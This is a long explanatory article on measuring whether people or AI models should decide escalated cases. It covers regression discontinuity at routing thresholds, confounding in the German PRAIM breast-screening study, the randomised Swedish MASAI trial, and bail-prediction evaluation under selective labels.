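There is stronger evidence against escalating many galaxies. Individual annotators were ten points less accurate than the model overall, and team accuracy fell as the system sent them more cases. But the reference standard was the majority vote of 30 annotators, and the "human" answer was one of those votes picked at random. A panel of all 30 would always be right by this standard, so the result applies to pipelines with a single reviewer per galaxy.

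On the X-rays, Palomba and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for men and women. At 80% coverage, it was 26.2 points for men, which was significant after the correction, and 14.5 points for women, which was not. They conclude that the system benefits male patients but not female patients. However, the p-value for women was 0.005, which is some evidence that they benefited too. Judging from the published p-values, the 12-point difference between the groups could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.1). A hospital would have good reason to collect more data on women, but this result doesn't show that escalation is ineffective for them.

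### When the model's answers are missing

An outside auditor may not be able to see the answers a model would have given on escalated cases, and running the model again may be expensive or have side effects. A hospital that adds a model to work doctors used to do has the reverse problem, because it has no doctors' verdicts on the cases the model takes.

Regression discontinuity can still estimate the effect at the cut-off. Suppose a router escalates every case with a model confidence below 0.80, and the log contains these figures:

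| Model confidence | Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | People | 84% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | People | 86% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | Model | 82% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | Model | 87% |

In the two middle bands, people are four points more accurate than the model. This comparison still favours the model, because its band contains slightly easier cases. Extending each trend to a confidence of exactly 0.80 gives 87% for people and 79.5% for the model, an estimated effect of 7.5 points at the cut-off. In practice, analysts fit the two lines to individual cases and give the most weight to those nearest the cut-off.

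The method relies on the continuity assumption that the accuracy people and the model would each have on the same cases changes smoothly with the score around the cut-off. If this holds, only the change of judge can explain a sudden jump in logged accuracy at the cut-off. Each judge's accuracy can still vary with the score, and the analyst doesn't need a measure of difficulty.

On the synthetic data, the threshold estimates ranged from −35.6 points at 20% coverage to 48.5 points at 60%. A negative estimate means the system was escalating too much, because the model was better than people on cases at the threshold, and a positive one means it was escalating too little. The estimates changed sign between 40% and 50% coverage, where team accuracy was also highest. An auditor could therefore use the sign of the estimate to tell an operator which way to move the threshold, without seeing any of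 the missing answers.

The method did much worse on real data. For the best systems on CIFAR-10H, hate speech and X-rays, only one of 27 threshold estimates was significant after the correction. When the researchers used the model's answers on the same three datasets, all three effects at 90% coverage were significant.

The only significant threshold estimate was 34.8 points, for hate speech at 90% coverage. The direct comparison suggests that this is too high. People led by about 30 points on the first tenth of texts escalated and by about 15 on the next, so their lead at the boundary was probably between the two. The estimate's margin of error includes 20 points, and estimates this noisy tend to be too large when they reach significance.

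The published p-values imply that the threshold estimate had about three times the standard error of the direct estimate, so it would need roughly ten times as many cases to be as precise. An operator who can log the model's answers to escalated cases should do so, since this is usually much less work than collecting the extra cases.

### Testing the continuity assumption

No test can prove the continuity assumption, because the log never contains both judges' answers on both sides of the cut-off. But an analyst can check some of the assumption's consequences.

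One check is whether the number of cases jumps at the cut-off. If technicians know the rule and retake scans until the score passes, unusually many cases will fall just beyond the cut-off, and these may differ from the cases just before it. Another check is whether anything that escalation can't have affected, such as patients' age, jumps at the cut-off. A third is whether accuracy jumps at false cut-offs, where the judge doesn't change.

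The Galaxy Zoo estimates failed the first and third checks. Most of the scores were close to a single value, so tiny differences in score corresponded to abrupt changes in accuracy. Several threshold estimates on this dataset were highly significant, all favouring the model, but they are not trustworthy. On the X-rays, the number of cases jumped at several of the cut-offs. The hate speech data passed every check.

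For the second check, Palomba and colleagues used random coin flips as the unaffected outcome. This can reveal a fault in the statistical software, but it can't reveal whether the cases on the two sides of the threshold differ, because coin flips have no connection to the cases. Characteristics of the cases, such as the length of a text or the age of a patient, would make a more demanding test.

Some violations would pass all three checks. For example, reviewers might try harder on cases they know the model has escalated, without any change in the cases themselves.

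### How far the results extend

These experiments used answers from existing datasets, often from an annotator picked at random, in place of a reviewer's answers. None of the annotators had received an escalated case. This is a good way to test the statistics, because it supplies answers that a real log would lack. But it can't show how accurate reviewers would be in a working pipeline, where they would see a different mix of cases and might know that the model was unsure.

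A threshold estimate also applies only to cases at the cut-off. These are the escalated cases that are easiest for the model, or those where the router predicts the smallest advantage for people. On hate speech, measuring the effect only at 70% coverage would have shown a small human lead or none, and would have missed the 30-point lead on the texts the router ranked highest for escalation.

The error could also be in the opposite direction, because people may do no better than the model on the hardest cases, as happened with many of the low-confidence oversight questions. Extending the trend lines far beyond the cut-off would give a figure for these cases, but we couldn't check it against the data.

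If different teams or periods use different thresholds, analysts can sometimes estimate the effect for all scores between the lowest and highest threshold. Palomba and colleagues suggest this for a platform whose moderators receive different amounts of content. The teams or periods must use the same model and have similar reviewers and broadly similar cases.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the threshold would move constantly. A language model answers queries and can pass them to a queue for experts. Escalating one query delays others, which adds to the cost of a review. The cost-minimising threshold, which is one minus the ratio of review cost to error cost, therefore falls as the queue grows. If an error costs 10 and a review costs 2 when the queue is short, the threshold is 80%. If a long queue raises the cost of a review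 to 6, the threshold falls to 40%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would go to an expert when the queue is short and straight to the user when it is long.

An analyst who assumed a single cut-off would misread this log, so operators need to record the threshold that applied to each case. Even with that record, comparing thresholds may be unfair, because the lower ones apply when reviewers are busiest.

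In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, the correct answer is also known only when an expert reviews the query. The log therefore has no accuracy figure for answers that were not escalated, so there is no jump to measure. The missing reviews can also affect routing. If the model's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a simple router may stop escalating queries at that level and never receive the reviews that would correct its mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming that the model is less reliable than the evidence suggests until enough reviews have accumulated.

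### Information that only the expert has

A person may have information that neither the model nor the router has. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, point out that a person with the same information as the best possible model can't beat it, because the model already makes the best use of that information. Real models fall short of this ideal, so people can still beat them without any extra information. But as models get closer to it, the case for escalation depends more on information that only people have.

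The router doesn't have this information either, so it has to use people's average accuracy. Suppose a model reads 80% of a certain type of scan correctly, whether or not the patient mentions a revealing symptom to the doctor. Half of the patients do, and the doctor reads 95% of their scans correctly but only 55% of the others.

| | Model | Doctor | Doctor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who mention the symptom | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
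| Other patients | 80% | 55% | −25 points |
| All patients | 80% | 75% | −5 points |

A router given only the scan should keep all of these cases, which gives an accuracy of 80%. A router also given the symptom would escalate half of them and reach 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router without the hidden information can match one that has it only if the same judge is better whatever the hidden information is. No threshold would recover the 7.5 points here, but recording the symptom where the router can use it would.

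An expert's information can be valuable even when escalating cases to the expert doesn't improve accuracy. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four equally likely answers is correct. The model knows one fact and the expert knows the other, so each is right half the time. No router can average better than 50% by choosing between them, so escalation has no effect on accuracy. But if the expert passes the second fact to a model that can use both, accuracy rises to 100%. An accurate evaluation of the deferral system would still show no benefit from the expert, because the system uses only the expert's final answer.

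Hidden information limits what these routers can achieve, but it doesn't bias estimates of their effect, because the score alone decides where each case goes and the doctor's private knowledge can't influence the routing. An analyst who has both judges' answers can compare them on the same patients. If the model's answers are missing, the analyst can compare patients just above and just below the cut-off, who should be equally likely to have mentioned the symptom.

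The bias returns when the data come from choices that people made using private knowledge. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives an example that translates easily into medicine. Suppose doctors choose between treatments A and B for patients whose records look identical. Half of the patients have an active lifestyle, which the doctors know about but don't record. Treatment A adds two points of health for active patients only, and treatment B adds one point for the other patients only. The doctors choose the better treatment 80% of the time.

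| | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own choices | 1.2 |
| Treatment A for everyone, as estimated from the records | 1.6 |
| Treatment A for everyone, in reality | 1.0 |

The estimate is too high because 80% of the patients who received A were active. An analyst who trusted it would replace the doctors with a rule that does worse.

Gao and Yin assume a limit, Γ, on how much the hidden information can change the odds that a doctor chooses a particular treatment. In the records, the odds of receiving A are even. The true odds are 4 to 1 for active patients and 1 to 4 for the rest, so Γ is 4. With that value, the worst-case benefit of giving everyone A is 1.0, and the system leaves the decision to the doctors. If the analyst set Γ at 2, the worst case would be about 1.3, and the system would wrongly prefer giving everyone A. The records don't show which value is correct, so the analyst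 needs outside knowledge or further data to choose Γ.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, start from the same kind of limit. They calculate a plausible range of outcomes for each action, and make escalation more likely the more the ranges overlap. Their method assumes that whoever receives the escalated cases will decide as the people in the records did, and they tested it only on synthetic and partly synthetic data. Both methods allow cautious decisions when the evidence is biased, but neither can give an exact figure for how much better people are.

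A known threshold protects the comparison only as long as people follow it. If doctors can use what they know to take cases back from the model, the patients on either side of the cut-off may no longer be alike.

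## Breast screening where radiologists chose when to use AI

In PRAIM, a study inside Germany's national breast screening programme, radiologists chose for each examination whether to read it with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists made the final decision in every case, so the study compares radiologists working with and without AI rather than a model with people. Because they also chose which examinations to read with AI, their choices confounded the comparison in a way the researchers hadn't planned for.

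The programme invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests.

### How an examination entered the AI group

The AI came from Vara, a Berlin company. It was part of a viewer, the software in which radiologists look at images and submit their reports. It could affect a reading in two ways:

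- Normal tag: examinations with very low suspicion scores carried the label "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see it before opening the images. This applied to 56.7% of examinations.
- Safety net: about 1.5% of examinations had very high suspicion scores. The radiologist first read these without any help. If they found nothing suspicious, the viewer showed an alert and marked the region in question, and they could change their verdict or keep it.

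The remaining examinations, about 42%, had neither a tag nor an alert.

An examination was placed in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report in the AI viewer, and in the control group otherwise. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For 58.7% of the AI group, only one reader used the AI viewer, so the effect of giving AI to both readers might be larger than the study's estimate.

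During the study, radiologists told the researchers and Vara about a habit that affected these groups. Some of them read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because suspicious examinations often go to a consensus conference, and the viewers did not display each other's annotations properly. For part of the study, the AI viewer also lacked a feature that enlarges all four images together, which helps with difficult cases.

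As a result, 59.4% of the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the control group. This difference matters because the tag is a strong predictor of cancer. Radiologists detected 14.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations without the tag and 0.17 per 1,000 with it. Based on the tags alone, the AI group should have had about 13% fewer detected cancers per woman than the control group, but it had 8% more.

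The radiologists were a second confounder. Some pairs rarely used the AI viewer and others nearly always did, and radiologists also differ in skill and in how readily they recall women. The researchers gave each of the 547 combinations of radiologists who read an examination together its own label, a "reader set".

### Raw and adjusted results

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for both the tag and the reader set. They also published the counts for each tag, so we can calculate what adjusting for the tag alone would do. In each cell of the table below, the AI group's figure comes first.

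| AI group and control group | Raw | Adjusted for tag only | Adjusted for tag and readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 and 6.0 | 6.9 and 5.6 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 and 38.4 | 46.6 and 36.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% and 15.6% | 14.7% and 15.3% | 17.9% and 14.9% |

The last row is the positive predictive value of recall, which is the share of recalls that lead to a cancer diagnosis. In the raw data, AI-supported reading finds slightly more cancers, but many more women are recalled and the positive predictive value is lower. After the full adjustment, it finds 17.6% more cancers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) with about the same number of recalls, so the positive predictive value is higher.

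The two confounders distorted different results. Switching software sent examinations with a low risk of cancer to the AI group, which hid much of the gain in detection. But it can't explain the AI group's higher recall rate, since women with a normal tag are seldom recalled. Adjusting for the tag alone widens the gap in recalls, making AI appear to increase them by more than a quarter. The gap closes only when the adjustment also includes the readers, probably because the radiologists who used AI most also tended to recall more women, or worked at sites that did.

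In the AI group, safety-net alerts led radiologists to change their verdict on 1,077 examinations, and 204 of those women had cancer, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That is probably true of most but not all, because the other reader may have flagged some of the same examinations. The alerts could plausibly account for most of the adjusted difference between the groups, which is 1.0 cancer per 1,000 women (0.3 to 1.7).

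Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. Of the 1.0 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women, about 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have harmed some of the women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

### From the causal graph to the weights

The researchers chose what to adjust for by drawing a causal graph. The most important arrows were:

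- cancer → normal tag → choice of viewer
- cancer → detection
- readers → choice of viewer
- readers → detection
- choice of viewer → detection

The last arrow represents the effect of AI. Two back-door paths also connect the choice of viewer to detection. One goes through the readers, and the other goes back through the tag to cancer and then to detection.

In this graph, cancer influences the choice of viewer only through the tag, so holding the tag fixed closes that path. Analysts cannot hold cancer itself fixed, because the data include only detected cancers. The reader set and the tag together close every back-door path, and neither is enough alone, so they form a minimal adjustment set.

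The full graph also includes age, breast density, screening round and whether a third radiologist supervised the reading. Adjusting for these four variables as well left the estimate at 17.6%. The graph implies 12 statements of the form "these two variables are unrelated once those others are fixed", and the data were consistent with all 12. Such tests can reveal a missing arrow between measured variables, but they are much less useful for detecting a cause that nobody recorded.

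The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate a propensity score for each examination. This score, e, is the probability that an examination with that reader set and tag would end up in the AI group.

They then used overlap weighting. Each examination counts in proportion to the chance that it would have gone to the other group, so an examination in the AI group has a weight of 1 − e and one in the control group has a weight of e. Suppose one pair of radiologists reads 10,000 examinations and often switches software:

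| | Normal tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of entering the AI group (e) | 80% | 25% |
| AI group | 4,800, no cancers found | 1,000, 15 cancers found |
| Control group | 1,200, no cancers found | 3,000, 36 cancers found |
| Weighted size of the AI group | 4,800 × 0.20 = 960 | 1,000 × 0.75 = 750 |
| Weighted size of the control group | 1,200 × 0.80 = 960 | 3,000 × 0.25 = 750 |

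In the raw data, the pair finds 2.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI (15 of 5,800) and 8.6 without it (36 of 4,200). But all the cancers are in the untagged examinations, where the pair finds 15 per 1,000 with AI and 12 without. After weighting, both groups contain the same mix of tags. The AI group has 15 × 0.75 = 11.25 weighted cancers among 1,710 weighted examinations, or 6.6 per 1,000, and the control group has 36 × 0.25 = 9, or 5.3 per 1,000. The AI group's rate is now 25% higher, as it is on the untagged examinations.

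Overlap weighting also works well when radiologists nearly always make the same choice. If a pair used the AI viewer for 99% of 10,000 similar examinations, their weighted size would be 99 in each group, compared with 2,500 for a pair that used it half the time. Inverse probability weighting would count each of the 100 control examinations 100 times, so one or two cancers among them could change the result considerably. The drawback of overlap weighting is that the estimate mostly describes radiologists who used both viewers regularly and provides little evidence about what would happen if those who avoided AI had to use it.

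Finally, the researchers used these weights in a simple regression of cancer detection on group membership. They also repeated the analysis in other ways. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave an increase of 19.0%. Comparing the groups within each combination of reader set and tag, which doesn't require a model of how radiologists chose, gave results in line with the main analysis. So did inverse probability weighting with the most extreme scores removed. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of weights or regression. But these checks all adjust for the tag and the readers, so they would share the same error if something else had influenced the choice of viewer.

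### The placebo check

A placebo check replaces the real treatment with a fake one that can't have an effect, then repeats the analysis. If the method works, the difference should be close to zero. Eisemann and colleagues ran this check while keeping the radiologists' reading behaviour in the data, and found a difference of 0.8% (−9.9% to 11.6%). They took this to indicate that no confounding remained.

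That conclusion is too strong, because the interval is consistent with a bias of about ten percent in either direction, which is more than half the estimated effect.

A placebo check also tests only for the kinds of bias that it reproduces. Suppose the fake choices of viewer depend on the tag and the readers, but not on anything the radiologists noticed in the images. The check can then show that the weights correct for the tag and the readers, but it would pass even if what the radiologists noticed had biased the real comparison. The coin flips that Palomba and colleagues used to test their threshold estimates had a similar weakness.

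### What the adjustment could miss

The adjustment assumes that two examinations with the same tag and the same readers are equally likely to show a detectable cancer, whichever viewer the radiologists used. This assumption could fail if radiologists chose a viewer after seeing something in the images. For example, a radiologist who noticed a faint shadow in the AI viewer might have switched to the ordinary software to enlarge all four images. If the shadow was a cancer, it would count for the control group, and the study would underestimate the benefit of AI. If radiologists instead turned to the AI when an image worried them, the study would overestimate the benefit.

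Such explanations are hard to tell apart in the results for examinations tagged normal. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 of these examinations in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group. They may have read less carefully when they saw the tag, or they may have changed viewers when an image tagged normal looked wrong. There were only 45 of these cancers in total, so the difference could also be due to chance.

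Another warning sign is that the AI group's examinations without a normal tag were somewhat more suspicious to begin with, a difference that the yes-or-no tag can't capture. Among these examinations, 3.7% had suspicion scores high enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% of untagged examinations in the control group, which is too large a difference to be chance. The AI calculated the scores for both groups before anyone read the images, so using the AI viewer can't have changed them. The difference may come entirely from which radiologists and sites used AI, in which case the adjustment for readers accounts for it. The study's public dataset records which examinations triggered the safety net, so other researchers can check whether the two groups match on this after weighting.

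For hidden choices to explain the whole result, detectable cancers would have to be about 18% more common in the AI group among examinations with the same tag and readers. That seems like a large difference, given that the one habit the radiologists described had the opposite effect. A smaller bias, enough to change the result from 17.6% to 10% or 25%, seems much more plausible.

The researchers also chose their method after they learned about the switching. They compared several methods on simulated data, where they knew the right answer, and picked the only one that was both unbiased and likely to detect a real effect. This is much better than picking the method with the most pleasing result, but a simulation includes only the biases its designers thought of. The version history of the analysis code, Eisemann and Baltus's *Code & supporting documents for Nationwide real-world implementation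 of AI for cancer* (2024), shows that they added the causal graph analysis in October 2024, during the journal's third round of revisions. The graph may still be right, but it was not a prediction that the data later confirmed.

Vara had a commercial interest in the outcome. It is listed among the authors' affiliations and collected the data through its own quality monitoring. The paper's second author, Stefan Bunk, is Vara's chief technology officer, according to *PRAIM*, the company's page about the study. The researchers published both the data and the code, so sceptics can at least rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

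Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, are more sceptical. They pooled PRAIM with four other non-randomised studies and found that 22% more cancers were detected with AI. Pooling three randomised or paired trials gave a 13% increase, with a much wider interval. They argue that confounding would produce this pattern of larger, more precise gains in weaker study designs, and they rate the certainty of the non-randomised evidence as very low.

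This is a sensible default, but it fits PRAIM less well than it fits the group. Ciurescu and colleagues worry mainly that radiologists who opted into AI differ from those who didn't. Adjusting for reader sets largely compares the same radiologists with and without AI, which removes lasting differences between radiologists but not differences between the examinations they chose to read with AI and the ones they didn't. PRAIM's raw result was also less favourable to AI than its adjusted one, and the gain was larger in the review's only randomised trial than in PRAIM.

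### A trial that randomised the workflow

That trial, MASAI, randomised 105,934 women in southwest Sweden. It used another company's AI, Transpara, which scored each examination from 1 to 10. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or more. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

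In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a computer randomly assigned each examination to one of the groups after a radiographer had taken the images. Before each reading session, the radiologist rolled a die and read for the control group on a roll of 1 to 3, or for the AI-supported group on a roll of 4 to 6.

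These two steps deal with PRAIM's two confounders. A computer assigned the examinations, so nothing in the images could influence which group they joined. Radiologists who liked AI also couldn't do most of the AI-supported reading, because the radiologists rolled a die. The one small exception was that only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, but 15 of the 16 qualified.

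The researchers also kept every woman in the group the computer had assigned her to. The AI software failed on 342 examinations, which radiologists then read in the usual way, but the results still counted for the AI-supported group. If the software fails more often on awkward images, moving those women to the control group would have made the groups' case mix differ again.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the screening itself. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds data on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

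| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls | 1,110 (20.9 per 1,000) | 1,027 (19.4 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
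| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers at screening (9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. Hernström and colleagues could compare these raw figures without propensity scores or a causal graph, and without knowing what makes an examination difficult or why a radiologist might prefer one viewer to another.

The trial's main purpose was to check that AI-supported reading, with far fewer second readers, didn't lead to many more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it is not good evidence that AI prevents interval cancers.

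Randomising women removes the routing confound, but the higher sensitivity with AI is still measured against a reference standard that depends partly on how hard each group's readers looked. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, and the known cancers are those found at screening plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, for totals of 420 and 355 known cancers. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so AI-supported reading seems to have found more of the cancers present. It found 76 more at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the following two years. Some of the other 65 are probably cancers that the next round of screening would have found. Some might never have caused harm, and chance may explain part of the difference.

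PRAIM's estimate of 17.6% and MASAI's of 29% are compatible, since their intervals overlap widely. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that PRAIM's adjustment worked, because the studies used different AI systems in different ways. Two radiologists read every examination in both PRAIM groups, while usually only one did in MASAI's AI-supported group. MASAI's Swedish programme also recalled about half as many women and included women from the age of 40. A much stronger test would be to randomise the choice of viewer at some of PRAIM's German sites and compare the result with the adjusted estimate from the others.

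### Skill within the workflow

MASAI randomised women between two complete workflows, so it supports a causal claim about which workflow finds more cancers. Within the AI-supported workflow, the AI's score rather than randomisation determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Comparing results between those two groups is therefore confounded by differences in the cases, as in any other data where cases are routed by a score.

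Lång and colleagues report figures for the first 80,000 or so women. In the AI-supported group, radiologists detected 72.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations with two readers (208 of 2,875) and 1.0 per 1,000 with one reader (36 of 36,815). The AI had sent nearly all the likely cancers to double reading, as intended, so the roughly 70-fold difference doesn't measure how much a second radiologist improves detection.

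AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading, but this overall gain could also include a loss among the lower-risk examinations, which had only one reader. The scores and marks may have added 1.4 among the high-risk examinations, with no cancers missed by dropping the second reader elsewhere. Or they may have added 2.0, while single reading missed 0.6 that a second radiologist would have caught. Both would produce the same totals for AI-supported and standard reading. A hospital would want to know which is true, because in the second case it could find still more cancers by giving some of the lower-risk examinations a second reader.

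The trial's images could help answer this. The AI did not score the control group's examinations during the trial, but the researchers planned to store the mammograms for later analysis. If they ran the same version of the AI on the control group's mammograms, they could compare the two groups at each score, because random assignment makes women with the same score comparable across the groups. They would be comparing one radiologist with AI to two without it for scores of 1 to 9, and two with AI to two without it for a score of 10.

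This would still not isolate the effect of each part of the workflow. Radiologists who know that an examination has a high score may read it differently, and the trial's designers intended them to. To measure the value of the second reader alone, researchers would have to randomly assign some examinations with the same score to either one or two readers, or compare examinations just above and below the cut-off for double reading.

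The AI's accuracy on its own is even harder to measure. Among those first 80,000 women, the AI gave 490 examinations its highest warning. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. The other 301 women had no follow-up tests at the time, so a cancer among them would appear in the data only if it was found later.

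## Bail decisions with missing outcomes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release the defendant before trial. The decision depends largely on a prediction of whether the person would miss a court date or commit another crime. Court records later show what happened with defendants who were released, but nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

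Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, study data in which an earlier decision determines whether an outcome is observed. An analyst can often replace a model's missing answers by running the model again, and can likewise run a risk model on every defendant. But nobody can check the scores of defendants a judge detained, because nobody observed what they would have done if released.

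Medical researchers have long known the same problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive test. The same problem arises when people supervise AI agents. If a reviewer blocks a command, the harm it might have done never happens, so no one can tell from the log whether the block was necessary.

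Scoring a model only on released defendants can be misleading. Suppose 200 defendants have the same criminal record, and a judge releases the 100 whose families came to court to support them. Of those 100, 20 miss a court date. Of the 100 the judge detains, 60 would have missed one. A model that sees only the record should predict a 40% risk for everyone in the group, but it would look too pessimistic because the failure rate among those released is 20%. A model that predicted 20% would look accurate. If the court relied on that model and released all 200, it would expect 40 missed court dates and get 80.

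Weighting the released cases doesn't solve this, because it corrects only for differences that appear in the record. It also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption here, because people whom every judge considers dangerous are never released.

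### Contraction

Judges differ greatly in strictness. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie's *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (2024) cites a 1932 study of New Jersey courts, which assigned defendants to judges at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges in a method they call contraction. It starts with the most lenient judge, whose cases have the fewest missing outcomes, and calculates what would have happened if a model had detained some of the people that judge released.

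Suppose a lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 90 fail (miss court or reoffend). A stricter judge hears 1,000 comparable cases and releases 800, of whom 72 fail. A model trained on other cases ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk. Detaining the riskiest 100 would lower the release rate to the stricter judge's 80%. Because the lenient judge released those 100, the records show how many of them failed. If 35 did, 55 failures remain among the other 800.

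| | Released | Detained | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 100 | 90 |
| Stricter judge | 800 | 200 | 72 |
| Lenient judge, then model | 800 | 200 | 55 |

The stricter judge detained 100 more people than the lenient one and had 18 fewer failures. Detaining the 100 people chosen by the model instead prevented 35 failures, while choosing 100 at random would have prevented about ten. At the same release rate, adding the model therefore leads to 17 fewer failures than the stricter judge had, a reduction of 24%.

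Contraction doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, but avoiding those guesses limits what it can test. It works only for release rates at or below the most lenient judge's. It also tests the model as an addition to that judge, because all 100 of the judge's detentions stay in place, including any based on something only the judge knew.

A model working alone might do better or worse than the stricter judge. Suppose it would have released 40 of the 100 people the lenient judge detained. To detain 200 in total, it would need to detain 140 of the other 900 instead of 100. If those 40 extra detentions prevented ten more failures, 45 would remain among people with known outcomes. The 40 people whom the lenient judge detained but the model would release could add anywhere from 0 to 40 failures, for a total between 45 and 85. This range narrows as the model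 agrees more with the lenient judge about whom to detain.

The comparison with the stricter judge depends above all on the court assigning cases as if at random. Suppose she works more night shifts and gets riskier defendants, so the people she releases fail 25% more often than with an ordinary mix of cases. With comparable cases, she would have had about 58 failures instead of 72, and most of the model's lead would disappear. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) notes that assignment may be random only among defendants who go to the same court and were arrested at the same time. Analysts then need to compare judges within those groups.

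The comparison also requires that judges affect failures only by deciding whom to release. If the stricter judge is better at persuading people to come back to court, she will have fewer failures and seem better at choosing whom to detain than she is.

Economists who use judge assignment to estimate the effects of detention usually also assume monotonicity, meaning that a stricter judge would detain everyone a more lenient judge detains. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) describes this assumption as less credible than random assignment. For example, one judge may be tough on drug charges and another on domestic violence. Contraction doesn't require monotonicity because it compares total failures, regardless of which defendants the judges detain.

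The comparison needs many cases. With 1,000 cases per judge, the 95% interval in the example runs from about four more failures with the model to 38 fewer, so even a 24% reduction could be due to chance.

### Simulated gains in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used contraction and other methods to compare a model with New York City judges. The data covered 758,027 pretrial release decisions following arrests between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model of many small decision trees to predict missed court dates from defendants' age, current charges and criminal history, then tested it on cases not used in training.

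In the main simulation, the model released the same share of defendants as the judges but detained different people, which reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7%. The model could instead have detained up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

Contraction alone can't produce these figures, because a model that ranks everyone afresh will release some people whom judges detained. The researchers estimated how those people would have behaved from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. If judges had good reasons for detaining people that the records don't show, the simulated gains are too large. Contraction doesn't rely on these estimates, and it also favoured the model. When the model added detentions to the most lenient judges' cases, those detentions prevented more failures than the stricter judges' extra detentions did. There is therefore good evidence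 that the model ranked defendants by risk better than the judges did, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the gains.

### What judges know and what they want

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government digest of the study, points out that judges may respond to information the model isn't given, such as a defendant's demeanour. If this information is valuable, the people judges release should be safer than their records suggest.

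Kleinberg and colleagues found little sign of this among the riskiest defendants. Judges released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated most likely to miss court, and more than half of those released did miss it. The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the recorded information. Following its predictions led to better results than following the judges, so the other factors that influenced the judges seem to have made their decisions worse on average. Some judges may still have had useful private information about some defendants.

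Another objection is that judges have aims besides getting people to court. They might care more about violent crime, or try to reduce racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues replied that every category of crime, including violent crime, fell in their simulations, and that a model could achieve gains while reducing racial disparities.

This is a good reply for aims that the researchers can measure, but judges may have other aims. A judge might knowingly release a risky defendant because the defendant looks after small children, and that wouldn't be a prediction error. The model also left out whether to set bail and how much, although bail gives judges options between simple release and detention.

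A report by the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) addressed both objections with a different method, developed by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method tests whether accurate predictions could explain a judge's decisions, given the judge's own aims and private information.

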